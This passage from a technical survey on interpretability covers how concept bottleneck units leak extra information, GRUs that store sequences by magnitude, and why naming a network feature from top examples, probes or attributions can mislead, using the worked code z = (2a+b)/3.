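| Third unit free | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| No third unit | 0.75 | 0.74 |

A partial leak could produce an AUC of 0.75, but so would a perfect two-concept code. Suppose the unit has four levels, ordered first by $c_1$ and then by $c_3$. Inputs with $c_3$ occupy the second and fourth levels, and inputs without it occupy the first and third. The input with $c_3$ ranks higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75 even though the unit determines $c_3$ completely. The measured values fit such a code but don't prove it, because a graded dependence on $c_3$ could give the same AUC. The two units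 also predicted each other's concepts with an AUC of about 0.65, which a clean code for $c_1$ and $c_3$ would not explain.

The free unit was meant to take over the missing concept, $c_3$, but did not do so reliably. Its AUC for $c_3$ averaged 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.4 across runs, and Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that it doesn't consistently align with $c_3$. The average is a little ambiguous, because an AUC near 0 means that the unit predicts $c_3$ very well with its sign flipped, and the wide spread suggests that this happened in some runs. The other two units are better evidence that spare capacity reduced the leak only slightly, since they still predicted $c_3$ with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69.

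Labelling every concept reduced it further but didn't remove it either. In the model with three labelled units, each unit predicted the other concepts with an AUC between 0.63 and 0.67. A unit that encoded only its own concept and, within each value of that concept, the task's answer would score 0.625, so most of what remains may come from every unit encoding the task's answer.

### Joint training

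All three of those models were trained jointly, so the task loss acted directly on their concept units. The concept loss pushes each unit towards its label, so the possible codes are no longer equally good, but a unit can still encode a second concept with only a small increase in concept loss. Suppose the unit for $a$ takes the values 0 and 0.1 when $a$ is absent and 0.9 and 1 when it is present, with the higher value in each pair meaning that $b$ is true. Every value still rounds to the correct label for $a$. Half of the inputs are off by 0.1, so the average squared error is 0.005. With cross-entropy, which is more common for yes-or-no labels, the average loss is about 0.05. If the task depends on $b$ and no other unit encodes it, encoding $b$ here can easily reduce the task loss by more than that.

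Raising the weight $\lambda$ on the concept loss increases the penalty for the shift. But with squared error, the penalty is proportional to the square of the shift, so halving the shift quarters the penalty, and the later layers can compensate with a readout twice as steep. In principle, then, no finite $\lambda$ prevents the unit from encoding the second concept, although noise in the unit's value limits how small a useful shift can be.

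Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues tested joint training in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), using the same knee x-rays as Koh and colleagues. For each of the ten clinical concepts, they shrank the bottleneck to a single unit and trained it on that concept. For comparison, they built a "concept oracle", which predicts the arthritis grade from the concept's true value.

| Bottleneck | Error on the grade with one concept (range over the ten concepts) | Error with all ten |
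|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

Each jointly trained unit predicted the grade about equally well, whichever concept it was supposed to represent, and nearly as well as all ten units together. The concept's true value alone would have predicted the grade much less well. Margeloiu and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between real-valued units and concepts that are often binary or categorical.

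They think sequential and independent training avoid the problem, because the encoder then has no incentive to learn the target. The table mostly supports this. However, sequential training slightly beat the oracle for nine of the ten concepts, so some extra information got through even without an incentive.

These results don't show that the extra information sat in separate value ranges. The arthritis grade is one number, so a unit could help predict it by drifting towards a general severity score, which would change the unit's values gradually. More generally, a successful prediction from soft values shows that they contain extra information, but not how they store it. Joint training seems able to produce either form, since the synthetic problem of Parisini and colleagues gave separate clumps at one value of $\lambda$ and a drift towards the task label at another.

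Interventions also provide some evidence. The forum post *universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck* replaced predicted concept values with the original labels in a version of the bird task with noisier labels. This hurt performance for both types of training, but it hurt jointly trained models much more. Their later layers evidently relied on details of the unit values that the labels lack.

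The ordinary concept loss requires only that the concept be predictable from the unit, not that the unit's value be predictable from the concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds the second requirement through information-bottleneck training.

### Soft outputs

Extra information can get into a feature even without joint training, as in the digit-parity test that Mahinpei and colleagues ran. They explain the test's 69% accuracy by the fact that a classifier's soft output depends on how far an input lies from the *decision surface*, the boundary the classifier uses to divide the space of inputs. Two images that are both clearly not a four can lie at different distances from this surface, so they get different values.

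In the parity test, these distances happened to track the images' first principal component, the single direction along which the images differ most. This component had a correlation of −0.72 with the value of the "is a four" unit and −0.67 with that of the "is a five" unit. It predicts parity with 86% accuracy on its own, so the units carried information about parity because they carried an approximate version of the component.

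Lockhart and colleagues give a simpler example of how this can produce separate value ranges. They sampled points in a plane from four round clusters, each with its own combination of a concept $C$ and a target $Y$.

| Centre of cluster | $C$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 |

Knowing $C$ does not help predict $Y$. The best straight boundary for $C$ is the horizontal line through the middle, so the unit's value depends on a point's height. From the lowest cluster to the highest, $Y$ is off, on, off, on. This is the same arrangement as the four-level code $(2a+b)/3$, with $C$ as the first concept and $Y$ as the second. A classifier that received only the soft value of $C$ predicted $Y$ with 86% accuracy, compared with 50% for the thresholded value. The unit was never trained on $Y$, but its value carried information about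 $Y$ because the clusters lay at different distances from the boundary.

How much extra information concept units carry depends partly on design choices unrelated to the concepts. In another synthetic problem, Mahinpei and colleagues used three mutually exclusive concepts whose true labels predicted the task with 74.5% accuracy. Sequentially trained concept units with unbounded outputs predicted it with 95.9% accuracy, close to the 99.3% that a network reached from the raw inputs. Restricting these outputs to between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function reduced accuracy to 89.5%. The sigmoid compresses values far from the boundary, which makes the differences among them harder to use but doesn't remove them.

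The concepts don't have to be meaningful. Mahinpei and colleagues took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and defined concepts by dividing the space of images with random flat boundaries. They then predicted whether each digit was even.

| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

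Accuracy rises in both columns, but for different reasons. A hard value has only two levels, so it can't be a shared feature. Using 100 hard values helps only because many crude yes-or-no answers about an image narrow down what it shows. The additional accuracy in the soft column comes from differences between soft values that give the same yes-or-no answer. Lockhart and colleagues attribute leakage to soft values alone. That seems right for the extra information inside a single feature, since thresholding removes it. But soft values alone don't explain why leakage in the majority task varied with the labels and the spare unit, because all three models there had soft values.

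#### Why decorrelating the units doesn't help

If units carry information about each other's concepts, an obvious remedy is to make the units statistically unrelated. Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced a method in 2020 that attempts this, called *concept whitening*. It removes the correlations between a layer's dimensions, then rotates the layer so that each labelled concept lies along its own dimension. Any remaining dimensions stay unlabelled.

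Mahinpei and colleagues trained such a model to decide whether handwritten digits from 1 to 6 were less than 4. They aligned two of its eight dimensions with "is a 1" and "is a 2", and gave it no examples for "is a 3". Most runs failed to align both concepts well, so they examined one run that passed all the method's purity checks. A small network given any one of the dimensions could still predict any of the three concepts with over 95% accuracy.

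In an image network, each dimension is a map of values across the image. The purity checks reduce this map to one number, but the rest of the network can use the whole map. The leaked information may therefore lie in the map's pattern, so the experiment is weak evidence about single numbers.

The other cause does apply to single numbers. Two quantities can be uncorrelated and still determine each other, because correlation measures only how well a straight line fits. For example, take the reordered code from the previous section, with its levels in the order 00, 01, 11, 10. The average of the feature is 1/2 whether $b$ is present or absent, so its correlation with $b$ is zero, yet two thresholds recover $b$ exactly. A test for correlation would therefore not detect the dependence between a unit holding $b$ and a unit holding this feature. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend minimising *mutual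 information* instead, at least when the concepts themselves are independent. Mutual information measures every kind of dependence.

### Too few units

When a bottleneck has fewer units than the task has concepts, it can't give each concept its own unit. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) study the case where the layer after the bottleneck is the last one and only computes weighted sums and turns them into class probabilities. They assume the true class probabilities come from weighted sums of hidden factors in the same way. The *effective dimension* of the task is the number of independent weighted sums that the probabilities depend on.

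If the bottleneck has at least as many units as the task's effective dimension, every network with the lowest possible loss represents the factors linearly, meaning that the part of the bottleneck that affects the output is a set of weighted sums of the factors. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a broad range of classification tasks. Zhou and Klindt prove that with fewer units, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. They tested this on a task with effective dimension 8. A nonlinear encoder achieved a lower loss than a linear one with two, four or six units, and both losses were close to zero with eight or ten.

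Linearity rules out the stranger re-encodings from the start of this section, but $u$ and $v$ are linear too, so a layer can be linear even when all its units are shared between concepts. One could then separate the concepts by combining several units, but not by looking at one unit alone.

Zhou and Klindt need further conditions to get one factor per unit. The bottleneck must have exactly as many units as there are factors, the units and the factors must be non-negative, and training must favour low activity while the units' spread stays fixed. For example, if two independent factors each have an exponential distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 1, a unit that mixes them equally, scaled to the same standard deviation, has a mean of about 1.41. Mixing therefore raises activity, so training that favours low activity keeps the factors apart. In their simulations, ReLU units lined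 up with single factors slowly, but a penalty on large weights sped this up. This part of the theory assumes continuous factors and no shortage of units, so it explains when shared features can be avoided more than it describes most bottlenecks.

The theorem for too few units doesn't specify the form of the nonlinear code. It also concerns a readout that can't apply thresholds and so could make little use of a digit-like code. A network that can process its bottleneck in several steps has more ways to decode it.

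#### Storing a sequence by magnitude

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) studied such a network in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. A *recurrent* network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its *state*, after each symbol. They used gated recurrent units, or GRUs, in which learned *gates* between 0 and 1 control how much of each new input enters the state. The network had to read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them in order. The state after the last symbol is a bottleneck because the network must produce its whole output from it.

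They trained networks with states of 48 to 1,024 numbers. The smallest repeated 95% of sequences without any error, the next smallest 97%, and the larger ones essentially all of them. Csordás and colleagues then tested three hypotheses about how the state stores the sequence:

- Each position has its own set of directions in the state, independent of those for other positions.
- Each pair of neighbouring symbols has its own set of directions.
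- Each symbol has one direction wherever it occurs, and its position determines how strongly the state contains that direction.

They call the last arrangement an "onion", because the symbols lie in layers of decreasing size. It is easiest to see in a toy model that they built by hand, in which each layer is 0.4 times as large as the one before. If $E_s$ is the pattern of values for symbol $s$, the state for the sequence "c, a, d" is

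$$h = E_c + 0.4\,E_a + 0.16\,E_d.$$

The layers after the first add up to less than $0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + \dots \approx 0.67$, however long the sequence is, so the first symbol dominates. The network outputs "c", receives "c" back as its next input, and subtracts $E_c$ from the state. Now $0.4\,E_a$ dominates, and the network outputs "a". This is much like reading binary digits one at a time, with a pattern of values in place of each digit.

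Csordás and colleagues tested the hypotheses by intervening on the trained GRUs. For the first two, they searched for a rotation of the state that would give each position, or each pair, its own coordinates. They replaced those coordinates with those from a different sequence and checked whether the output changed in exactly the right places. For the onion hypothesis, they learned a pattern for each symbol and a scale for each position. To change a "b" in position 2 to a "c", they added the difference between the two patterns, multiplied by the scale for position 2.

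| Size of state | Separate positions | Separate pairs | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the two smallest networks, only the onion intervention worked. Their gates all closed gradually and together over the sequence, as expected if each symbol enters the state at a smaller scale than the last. In the largest network, different gates closed sharply at different positions, which gives each position its own part of the state.

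The onion intervention also succeeds on the large networks, which clearly have separate directions for each position, so a successful intervention doesn't identify the code by itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) raises a more general concern, that a flexible learned intervention may "learn the task" on its own. In that paper, a nonlinear intervention gave near-perfect results throughout a model's training, while a linear one stayed closer to the model's actual performance. The onion intervention is much less flexible than that nonlinear one. When Csordás and colleagues removed its ability to fit the scales, its accuracy on the 64-number networks dropped from 87% to 21%. The case for the onion code in small networks therefore rests on the failure of the alternatives and on the gates, as well as on the intervention.

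Small size alone did not produce this code. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks that did not receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence, and so had no convenient way to peel off a layer. With a state of 64 numbers, these networks still solved the task, but the pairs intervention worked 95% of the time and the onion intervention only 41%. A simple linear readout recovered 89% of whole sequences from their states, compared with 1% for the original networks of the same size. So training produced the magnitude code only when space was short and the rest of the network could decode it, and otherwise produced a more linear code.

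The onion code plausibly saves space because it needs only 30 directions and a set of scales, while linear codes have to distinguish all 270 combinations of thirty symbols and nine positions by direction. Csordás and colleagues suggest that language models are under similar pressure to save space, because they represent very many properties in a relatively small state, but they did not test this. The code also suits a task in which the network needs the symbols strictly in order. It would be a poor way to store facts that a model has to look up in any order.

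An onion code resembles a shared feature in that one direction carries several concepts at different scales, so choosing a better direction can't separate them. But it is not quite a shared feature in the sense of one number with several value ranges, because the magnitudes belong to patterns spread over the whole state, and the state's individual numbers need not have clean ranges. A more direct example, covered below under measurement, is a node with three values in a network that counts brackets.

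Later examples of magnitude codes are scarce. *Recurrent neural networks approximate continuous functions* (2026) packs a whole sequence of symbols into one real number so that a continuous piecewise linear function can read the first symbol, but this code was constructed for a proof, not learned in training. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list the known exceptions to the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. Most involve circles or spirals, such as a circle for the days of the week, and the GRU result is the only magnitude code. Such codes may be rare outside small recurrent networks. Researchers may also be missing them, since Csordás and colleagues point out that most intervention techniques can find only linear codes.

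## Why naming features one at a time goes wrong

The code $z = (2a+b)/3$ lets us test interpretation methods against a known answer. As before, $a$ stands for "red wing" and $b$ for "curved beak", and the two are independent. Suppose also that each occurs in half of the inputs, so that $z$ takes its four values equally often. The value of $z$ determines both concepts exactly, but most of the usual methods fail to detect this, and several give $z$ a wrong or incomplete name with a high score.

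### Top-activating examples

The simplest way to name a feature is to collect the inputs with its highest values and look for what they have in common. For $z$, these inputs all show a red wing and a curved beak, so the obvious name is "red wing and curved beak". Someone who looks only at these inputs won't see that $z$ is lower for birds with only a red wing, and lower still for birds with only a curved beak.

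*Network Dissection* (2017) turned this into an automatic procedure for image networks. For each unit, it sets a threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's values exceed across every location in every image of a labelled dataset. It then compares the regions above the threshold with the regions that show each labelled concept. The score is the *intersection over union* (IoU), the area in both regions divided by the area in at least one. A unit might match several concepts, but the method keeps only the label with the highest score.

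On $z$, this procedure can pick the wrong concept. Suppose that 10% of locations show a red wing, 8% show a curved beak, and 0.8% show both. The locations that show both are enough to fill the top 0.5% of values, so every location above the threshold shows both concepts. The IoU is then 0.5% divided by the concept's own frequency, which is 0.05 for "red wing" and 0.0625 for "curved beak". The unit gets the name "curved beak" because curved beaks are rarer, even though its correlation is 0.91 with red wings and only 0.41 with curved beaks.

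This would matter less if a feature's lower values had little effect on the network. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this effect in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron at a time to zero, recorded how much accuracy and loss changed on each image, and added up the sizes of these changes.

| Images with the neuron's highest values | Share of its total effect, all layers | Share of its total effect, last block of layers |
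|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

The first row corresponds to 15 images, the only ones that MILAN, a popular naming method, uses. An image in the top 0.2% has about eight times the average effect, but most of the total effect comes from images with lower values. However, the total ignores whether a change helped or hurt, so many small, haphazard changes at low values can add up to a large share. The lower values could also be weaker cases of the same concept.

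Some neurons respond to different concepts at different activation levels. Oikarinen and Weng divided the activation range of neuron 136, in the last block of an image network, into eight equal parts and plotted which classes of image fell into each. The highest activations came from snow and skiing, and lower ones from dog-like animals. Methods that use only the highest activations therefore identify the snow and miss the dogs. This is probably the closest published example of a shared feature in an image network, though the plot doesn't establish that later layers treat the two ranges differently. Because each image in the dataset has only one class label, the plot also can't show how the neuron responds to a dog in the snow.

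Which inputs count as top examples also depends on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined neurons in the final layer of the language model BERT. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Across 25 randomly chosen neurons, annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of random sets. However, they found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four datasets.

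When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared datasets in pairs, the ranges of a neuron's top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, one dataset's top values were lower than the other's, so someone using only the dataset with the higher values would not have looked at the lower range. However, random directions in the layer showed the same illusion as neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute it mainly to the datasets occupying different regions of the layer's space, and to similar sentences lying close together within each region. That explanation doesn't require shared features, but it has the same practical consequence for anyone who names a neuron from its top examples.

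### Correlations and probes

Using every input rather than the top few gives a better but still misleading picture of $z$. The correlation of $z$ is 0.89 with $a$ and 0.45 with $b$, and its AUC is 1 for $a$ and 0.75 for $b$. A researcher seeing these figures would probably conclude that $z$ is a red-wing feature with some contamination from curved beaks, even though $z$ encodes both without error.

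A linear probe on this single feature does even worse. Logistic regression, the most common kind, fits an S-shaped curve and predicts "present" wherever the curve is above one half. The four levels are symmetric, so the best curve for $b$ crosses one half at $z = 1/2$. The probe is then right at 0 and 1 but wrong at 1/3 and 2/3, so it is no more accurate than random guessing. Moving the threshold to 1/6 or 5/6 would raise the accuracy to 75%, the highest possible with one threshold.

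Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, note that a probe can fail either because the network doesn't represent the concept or because it encodes the concept non-linearly, and that poor accuracy makes this failure easy to detect. However, we can't tell from poor accuracy which explanation is right, and for $b$ it would wrongly suggest that the network doesn't represent the concept.

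High accuracy is also weak evidence that a probe detects the concept itself. For each of 148 concepts, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a probe on a whole layer of ResNet-50, collected images that it wrongly classified as containing the concept, and trained a second probe to recognise those images. Although the second probe was trained without any true examples of the concept, it detected the concept with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first probe. Both probes relied heavily on things that merely tend to accompany the concept.

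Some scores detect bad names better than others. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show that asking people whether a name fits the top examples measures only recall, the share of high-value inputs that the name covers. By this measure, "animal" is a perfect name for a neuron that responds only to pets. They tested 18 scores to see whether each one falls when the name becomes too narrow or too broad. Recall, AUC and the difference in average values each failed at least one test, while correlation, IoU and a few others passed both.

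They describe passing as necessary but not sufficient. For example, the name "red wing" has a correlation of 0.89 with $z$ but omits one of the two concepts $z$ encodes. Oikarinen and Weng found that the names Network Dissection gave to neurons near the end of ResNet-50 had an average correlation of 0.12 with the neurons' actual values, and that their own, more detailed descriptions reached 0.38. A researcher who got 0.89 would therefore have good reason to accept the name and stop looking for a second concept.

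Checking a name against all inputs is also expensive when people do the rating. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that checking one name for one neuron this way would cost about $600. They cut the cost by a factor of about 150, mostly by choosing the images that affect the correlation most. Earlier studies usually showed human raters only the top examples.

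### Weights and attributions

We can also try to interpret a feature by how later layers use it. A positive weight from a feature to an output normally suggests that the feature promotes that output. But the step readout of $b$ combines three threshold units with weights of $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$, so no single weight captures the effect of $z$ on $b$. Their sum is misleading too. Raising $z$ from 1/3 to 2/3 turns $b$ off and $a$ on, even though a total of $+1$ suggests that raising $z$ turns $b$ on.

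Attribution methods estimate how much a feature contributed to a particular output, often from the slope of the output with respect to the feature. If the later layers apply steep ramps to $z$, the slope is zero at every value $z$ normally takes, so the feature gets no credit for either concept. Some methods instead compare the output with its value at a reference point such as $z = 0$. This works when the output is $b$ itself, but not when the output is "exactly one of the two concepts is present". That output is 0 both at $z = 0$ and at $z = 1$, the value when both concepts are present, so the feature again gets no credit for an input with both.

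One might expect a simple linear layer to avoid these problems. The second part of the bird model that Koh and colleagues built is such a layer. It gives each species a score that changes in a straight line with each concept value, and the species with the highest score wins. Suppose that four species differ only in $a$ and $b$, that birds of species $k$ have the value $z_k$, and that the layer gives this species the score

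$$2 z_k z - z_k^2 \;=\; z^2 - (z - z_k)^2.$$

The model then predicts the species whose value is closest to $z$. This layer can't compute $b$ as a separate output, but it can assign a different species to each range of values. The species with only a curved beak has $z_k = 1/3$ and therefore a weight of $2/3$. Although this weight is positive, raising $z$ far enough above $1/3$ makes the model predict the next species instead. This example is hypothetical, but the design of such a model doesn't rule it out.

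### Interventions and human corrections

When an experimenter intervenes on a shared feature, the value they choose affects more than one concept. Setting $z$ to 1 to assert $a$ also asserts $b$, and setting it to 0 to deny $a$ also denies $b$. Interventions have this problem even though they measure what a feature does and so should be more informative than correlations.

Removing the feature's information is just as awkward. A common method is to replace the value with its average, which Oikarinen and Weng use as the zero point for one of their scores. The average of $z$ is 0.5, which no input produces and which lies exactly on the threshold for $a$. With ramps, both readouts return 0.5, and a little noise can turn this into "red wing only" or "curved beak only". The experiment then partly measures how the network responds to a value that never occurs in normal use. Replacing $z$ with 0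 avoids this, but it signals to the later layers that neither concept is present. Copying the value from a randomly chosen input is better because it keeps $z$ within its normal ranges.

The same difficulty affects people who correct a concept bottleneck model. A person says only "yes" or "no", and someone has to convert that answer into a value for the unit. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* points out that the model doesn't define this conversion. For units with unbounded scores, the usual convention, from Koh and colleagues, is to set the unit to the 5th percentile of its values for "no" and the 95th for "yes".

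For $z$, those percentiles are 0 and 1. Suppose the model has missed a red wing, so the correction sets $z$ to 1. If the bird also has a curved beak, $z$ should rise from 1/3 to 1, and the correction works. If the bird has no curved beak, $z$ should rise only from 0 to 2/3, so the correction wrongly adds a curved beak. The correction can do harm even when the model was already right about the red wing, because it can move a correct $z$ of 2/3 to 1. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that swapping a predicted value for a percentile can make the final prediction worse even if the two values agree about the concept.

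*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists several alternatives. One sets the probability to 0.05 or 0.95, and another looks for values that fit the person's answer while staying within a plausible distance of the model's own prediction. A rule that stays as close as possible to the original value would move $z$ to just above 1/2, which means "red wing only". This is right for exactly the birds that the percentile rule gets wrong. Adding 2/3 to $z$ always works, because it turns $a$ on and leaves $b$ as it was, but nobody would choose this correction without knowing the code.

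Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define *intervention harm* as an increase in average task error caused by correcting concepts. They found more of it when the labelled concepts did not fully determine the answer. In practice, people would correct only some concepts, since a model can have hundreds. Training a model to do well after correcting every concept reduced the harm from full corrections but did not reliably prevent harm from partial ones.

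### Automatic descriptions

Sparse autoencoders have far too many features for people to inspect, so researchers use language models to describe the features. An explainer model reads texts on which a feature was active and proposes a short description. A second model uses the description to predict the feature's behaviour on other texts, and the description is scored on how good those predictions are.

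In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, an early version of this approach, GPT-4 described neurons in GPT-2, each from the five excerpts where its value was highest. For over 1,000 neurons, the description scored at least 0.8, which according to OpenAI means that it accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". This is a fairly modest claim, and OpenAI also warned that a neuron's behaviour may be too complex for a short description.

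Researchers still rely on top examples to name features. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses the ten highest-activating sentences and calls this standard, and *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes the equivalent for images as the existing approach. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses the maximum activation to train the explainer. A language model writes texts that fit each candidate description, and training favors the description whose texts produce the highest single activation. In one case, a text reached 135.5 on a feature whose recorded maximum was 80.6. This is good evidence that the description captures something that activates the feature strongly, but the method would favor a description of the feature's top range over one of a middle range.

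In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of choosing the examples. They gave the explainer 40 short excerpts per feature, taken from those with the strongest activation, at random from all excerpts that activated the feature, or evenly from ten bands of activation strength. Descriptions based on the top examples were concise and excluded inactive texts well, but often failed on texts with weaker activation. Descriptions based on the whole range covered more but were sometimes too vague to be useful. Paulo and colleagues add that scoring on top examples alone would have hidden this difference.

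A shared feature produces the same dilemma. In a sparse autoencoder, a feature counts as active when its value is above zero, so $z$ is active for a bird with either concept. Paulo and colleagues judge a description mainly by how well it separates active from inactive texts, and test it on equal numbers of each. Four possible descriptions of $z$ would score as follows:

| Description | Correlation with $z$ | Accuracy at separating active from inactive inputs |
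|---|---|---|
| Red wing | 0.89 | 83% |
| Curved beak | 0.45 | 83% |
| Red wing and curved beak | 0.77 | 67% |
| Red wing or curved beak | 0.77 | 100% |

All four names fit every top example. "Red wing" is the best name by correlation, and "red wing or curved beak" is the best by accuracy. An explainer that sees only top examples would most likely propose "red wing and curved beak". None of these names shows that the feature's value distinguishes the cases.

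Some recent methods give the explainer more information about a feature's values. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups the example texts by activation strength and scores a description by how well a model can use it to predict which group a text came from. The description could say what each group contains, but it is limited to 20 words. The score is also a rank correlation, and "red wing" alone would still get 0.89 on $z$.

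A person reviewing such examples might also discard the feature. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for diagnosing failed descriptions. One of its categories is for features that respond to varied examples "with no coherent pattern". The paper treats this as a fault of the autoencoder and suggests filtering out such features as noise. A shared feature could easily be put in that category, because examples from its different ranges may have nothing in common.

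#### Several descriptions per feature

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) dropped the assumption that each feature needs only one description. PRISM selects 1,000 texts on which a feature is strongly active, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model describe each cluster. It found a very mixed set of concepts for one neuron that earlier work had called possibly monosemantic.

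Kopf and colleagues score a description by generating texts that fit it and measuring how often the feature's value is higher on those texts than on random ones.

| Features | Best of PRISM's five descriptions | Average of the five | Best single-description method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Autoencoder features for GPT-2 Small | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
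| Autoencoder features for Gemma | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

The first column favors PRISM because it compares the best of five descriptions with a single one. The average is a harsher comparison, and PRISM is ahead on it only for GPT-2 XL, by very little. Still, one good description among five is useful if the others also describe something real.

PRISM would not solve the problem with $z$, however. It takes all its texts from the top 1% of values and clusters them by meaning, not by value. For $z$, all those texts would show both concepts, so the five descriptions would all be varieties of "red wing and curved beak". PRISM can find several concepts that share the highest range, but not one that occupies only a lower range. Kopf and colleagues also note that, with a fixed number of clusters, the descriptions may leave out some of a feature's most important concepts.

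A description that predicts a feature's values may still be little help in predicting its effects. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) used GPT-4's descriptions to choose which neurons to intervene on. On most tasks, this worked about as well as choosing neurons at random. The paper also found no task in which intervening on a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. This is probably because these models spread each concept over hundreds of neurons. The results are therefore evidence against naming neurons one at a time, but not evidence for shared features.

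### When one name is good enough

The example is deliberately a hard case for naming, because the feature's four values are equally common and the later layers use all of them. If either condition fails, one name may be enough.

If curved beaks occur in only 1% of inputs, $z$ is almost always close to 0 or 2/3, its correlation with $a$ rises to 0.995, and "red wing" describes $z$ correctly nearly all the time. The exceptions may still matter in some applications, such as a medical model where the rare concept is the dangerous one.

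A single name can also work if the later layers apply only one threshold to $z$. If that threshold is 1/2, the feature functions as a red-wing detector, and the information about $b$ is present but unused. Setting $z$ to 1 then does no harm. This may partly explain why Koh and colleagues found that independently trained models responded better to corrections, since the second part of such a model is never trained to use values between 0 and 1. One can test for a single threshold by varying $z$ across its whole range, with everything else fixed, and counting how often the output switches. The test needs many different inputs, because the effect of $z$ may depend on other features.

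*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that corrections can still work when a concept's representation carries extra information, provided that they don't overwrite this information and that the information about each concept stays in its own place. Some models meet the first condition by representing each concept with a list of numbers and swapping one list for another. This isn't possible with a single number, so overwriting $z$ always overwrites $b$.

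Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting a concept can backfire even when the information is kept apart, so shared features are not the only cause. In their models, a separate set of values holds the extra information and stays unchanged during a correction. They construct cases in which each concept's information is exactly where it should be and the separate values hold nearly everything else that matters, yet correcting a concept increases the error by an arbitrarily large amount. This can happen because the later layers may have learned to use the separate values in a way that depends on the model's usual mistakes.

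When several concepts share a feature, no single name describes the whole feature, but other kinds of analysis can still recover the concepts. A linear probe on both units can do this for the rotated pair $u$ and $v$ from the previous section, and a probe with several thresholds can do it for $z$ alone. Clustered compositional explanations and the NeuronLens method of Haider and colleagues attach concepts to ranges of a feature's values instead of to the whole feature.

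Even a single formula can be enough to describe a feature correctly. Oikarinen and Weng describe each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, and $z$ is exactly such a sum, two thirds "red wing" plus one third "curved beak". A weighted sum would not work for the reordered code 00, 01, 11, 10, because the best one gives "curved beak" a weight of zero. All of these analyses also require labels for $b$, or at least some reason to suspect that $z$ encodes it.

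## Measuring how much a feature carries beyond one concept

The usual unit of information is the bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The *entropy* of a variable $X$ is its average information content in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x).$$

The feature $z = (2a+b)/3$ takes four values equally often, so its entropy is 2 bits. The concepts $a$ ("red wing") and $b$ ("curved beak") have 1 bit each. *Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another,

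$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X \mid Y)$ is the entropy of $X$ that remains, on average, for someone who knows $Y$.

Since $z$ determines both concepts, $I(z;a)$ and $I(z;b)$ are both 1 bit. A feature named "red wing" should carry one bit, but $z$ carries two. Mutual information is equal for the two concepts, whereas correlation made $b$ look like slight contamination. Reordering the code to 00, 01, 11, 10 leaves both mutual information values unchanged, even though the correlation between $z$ and $b$ is then zero.

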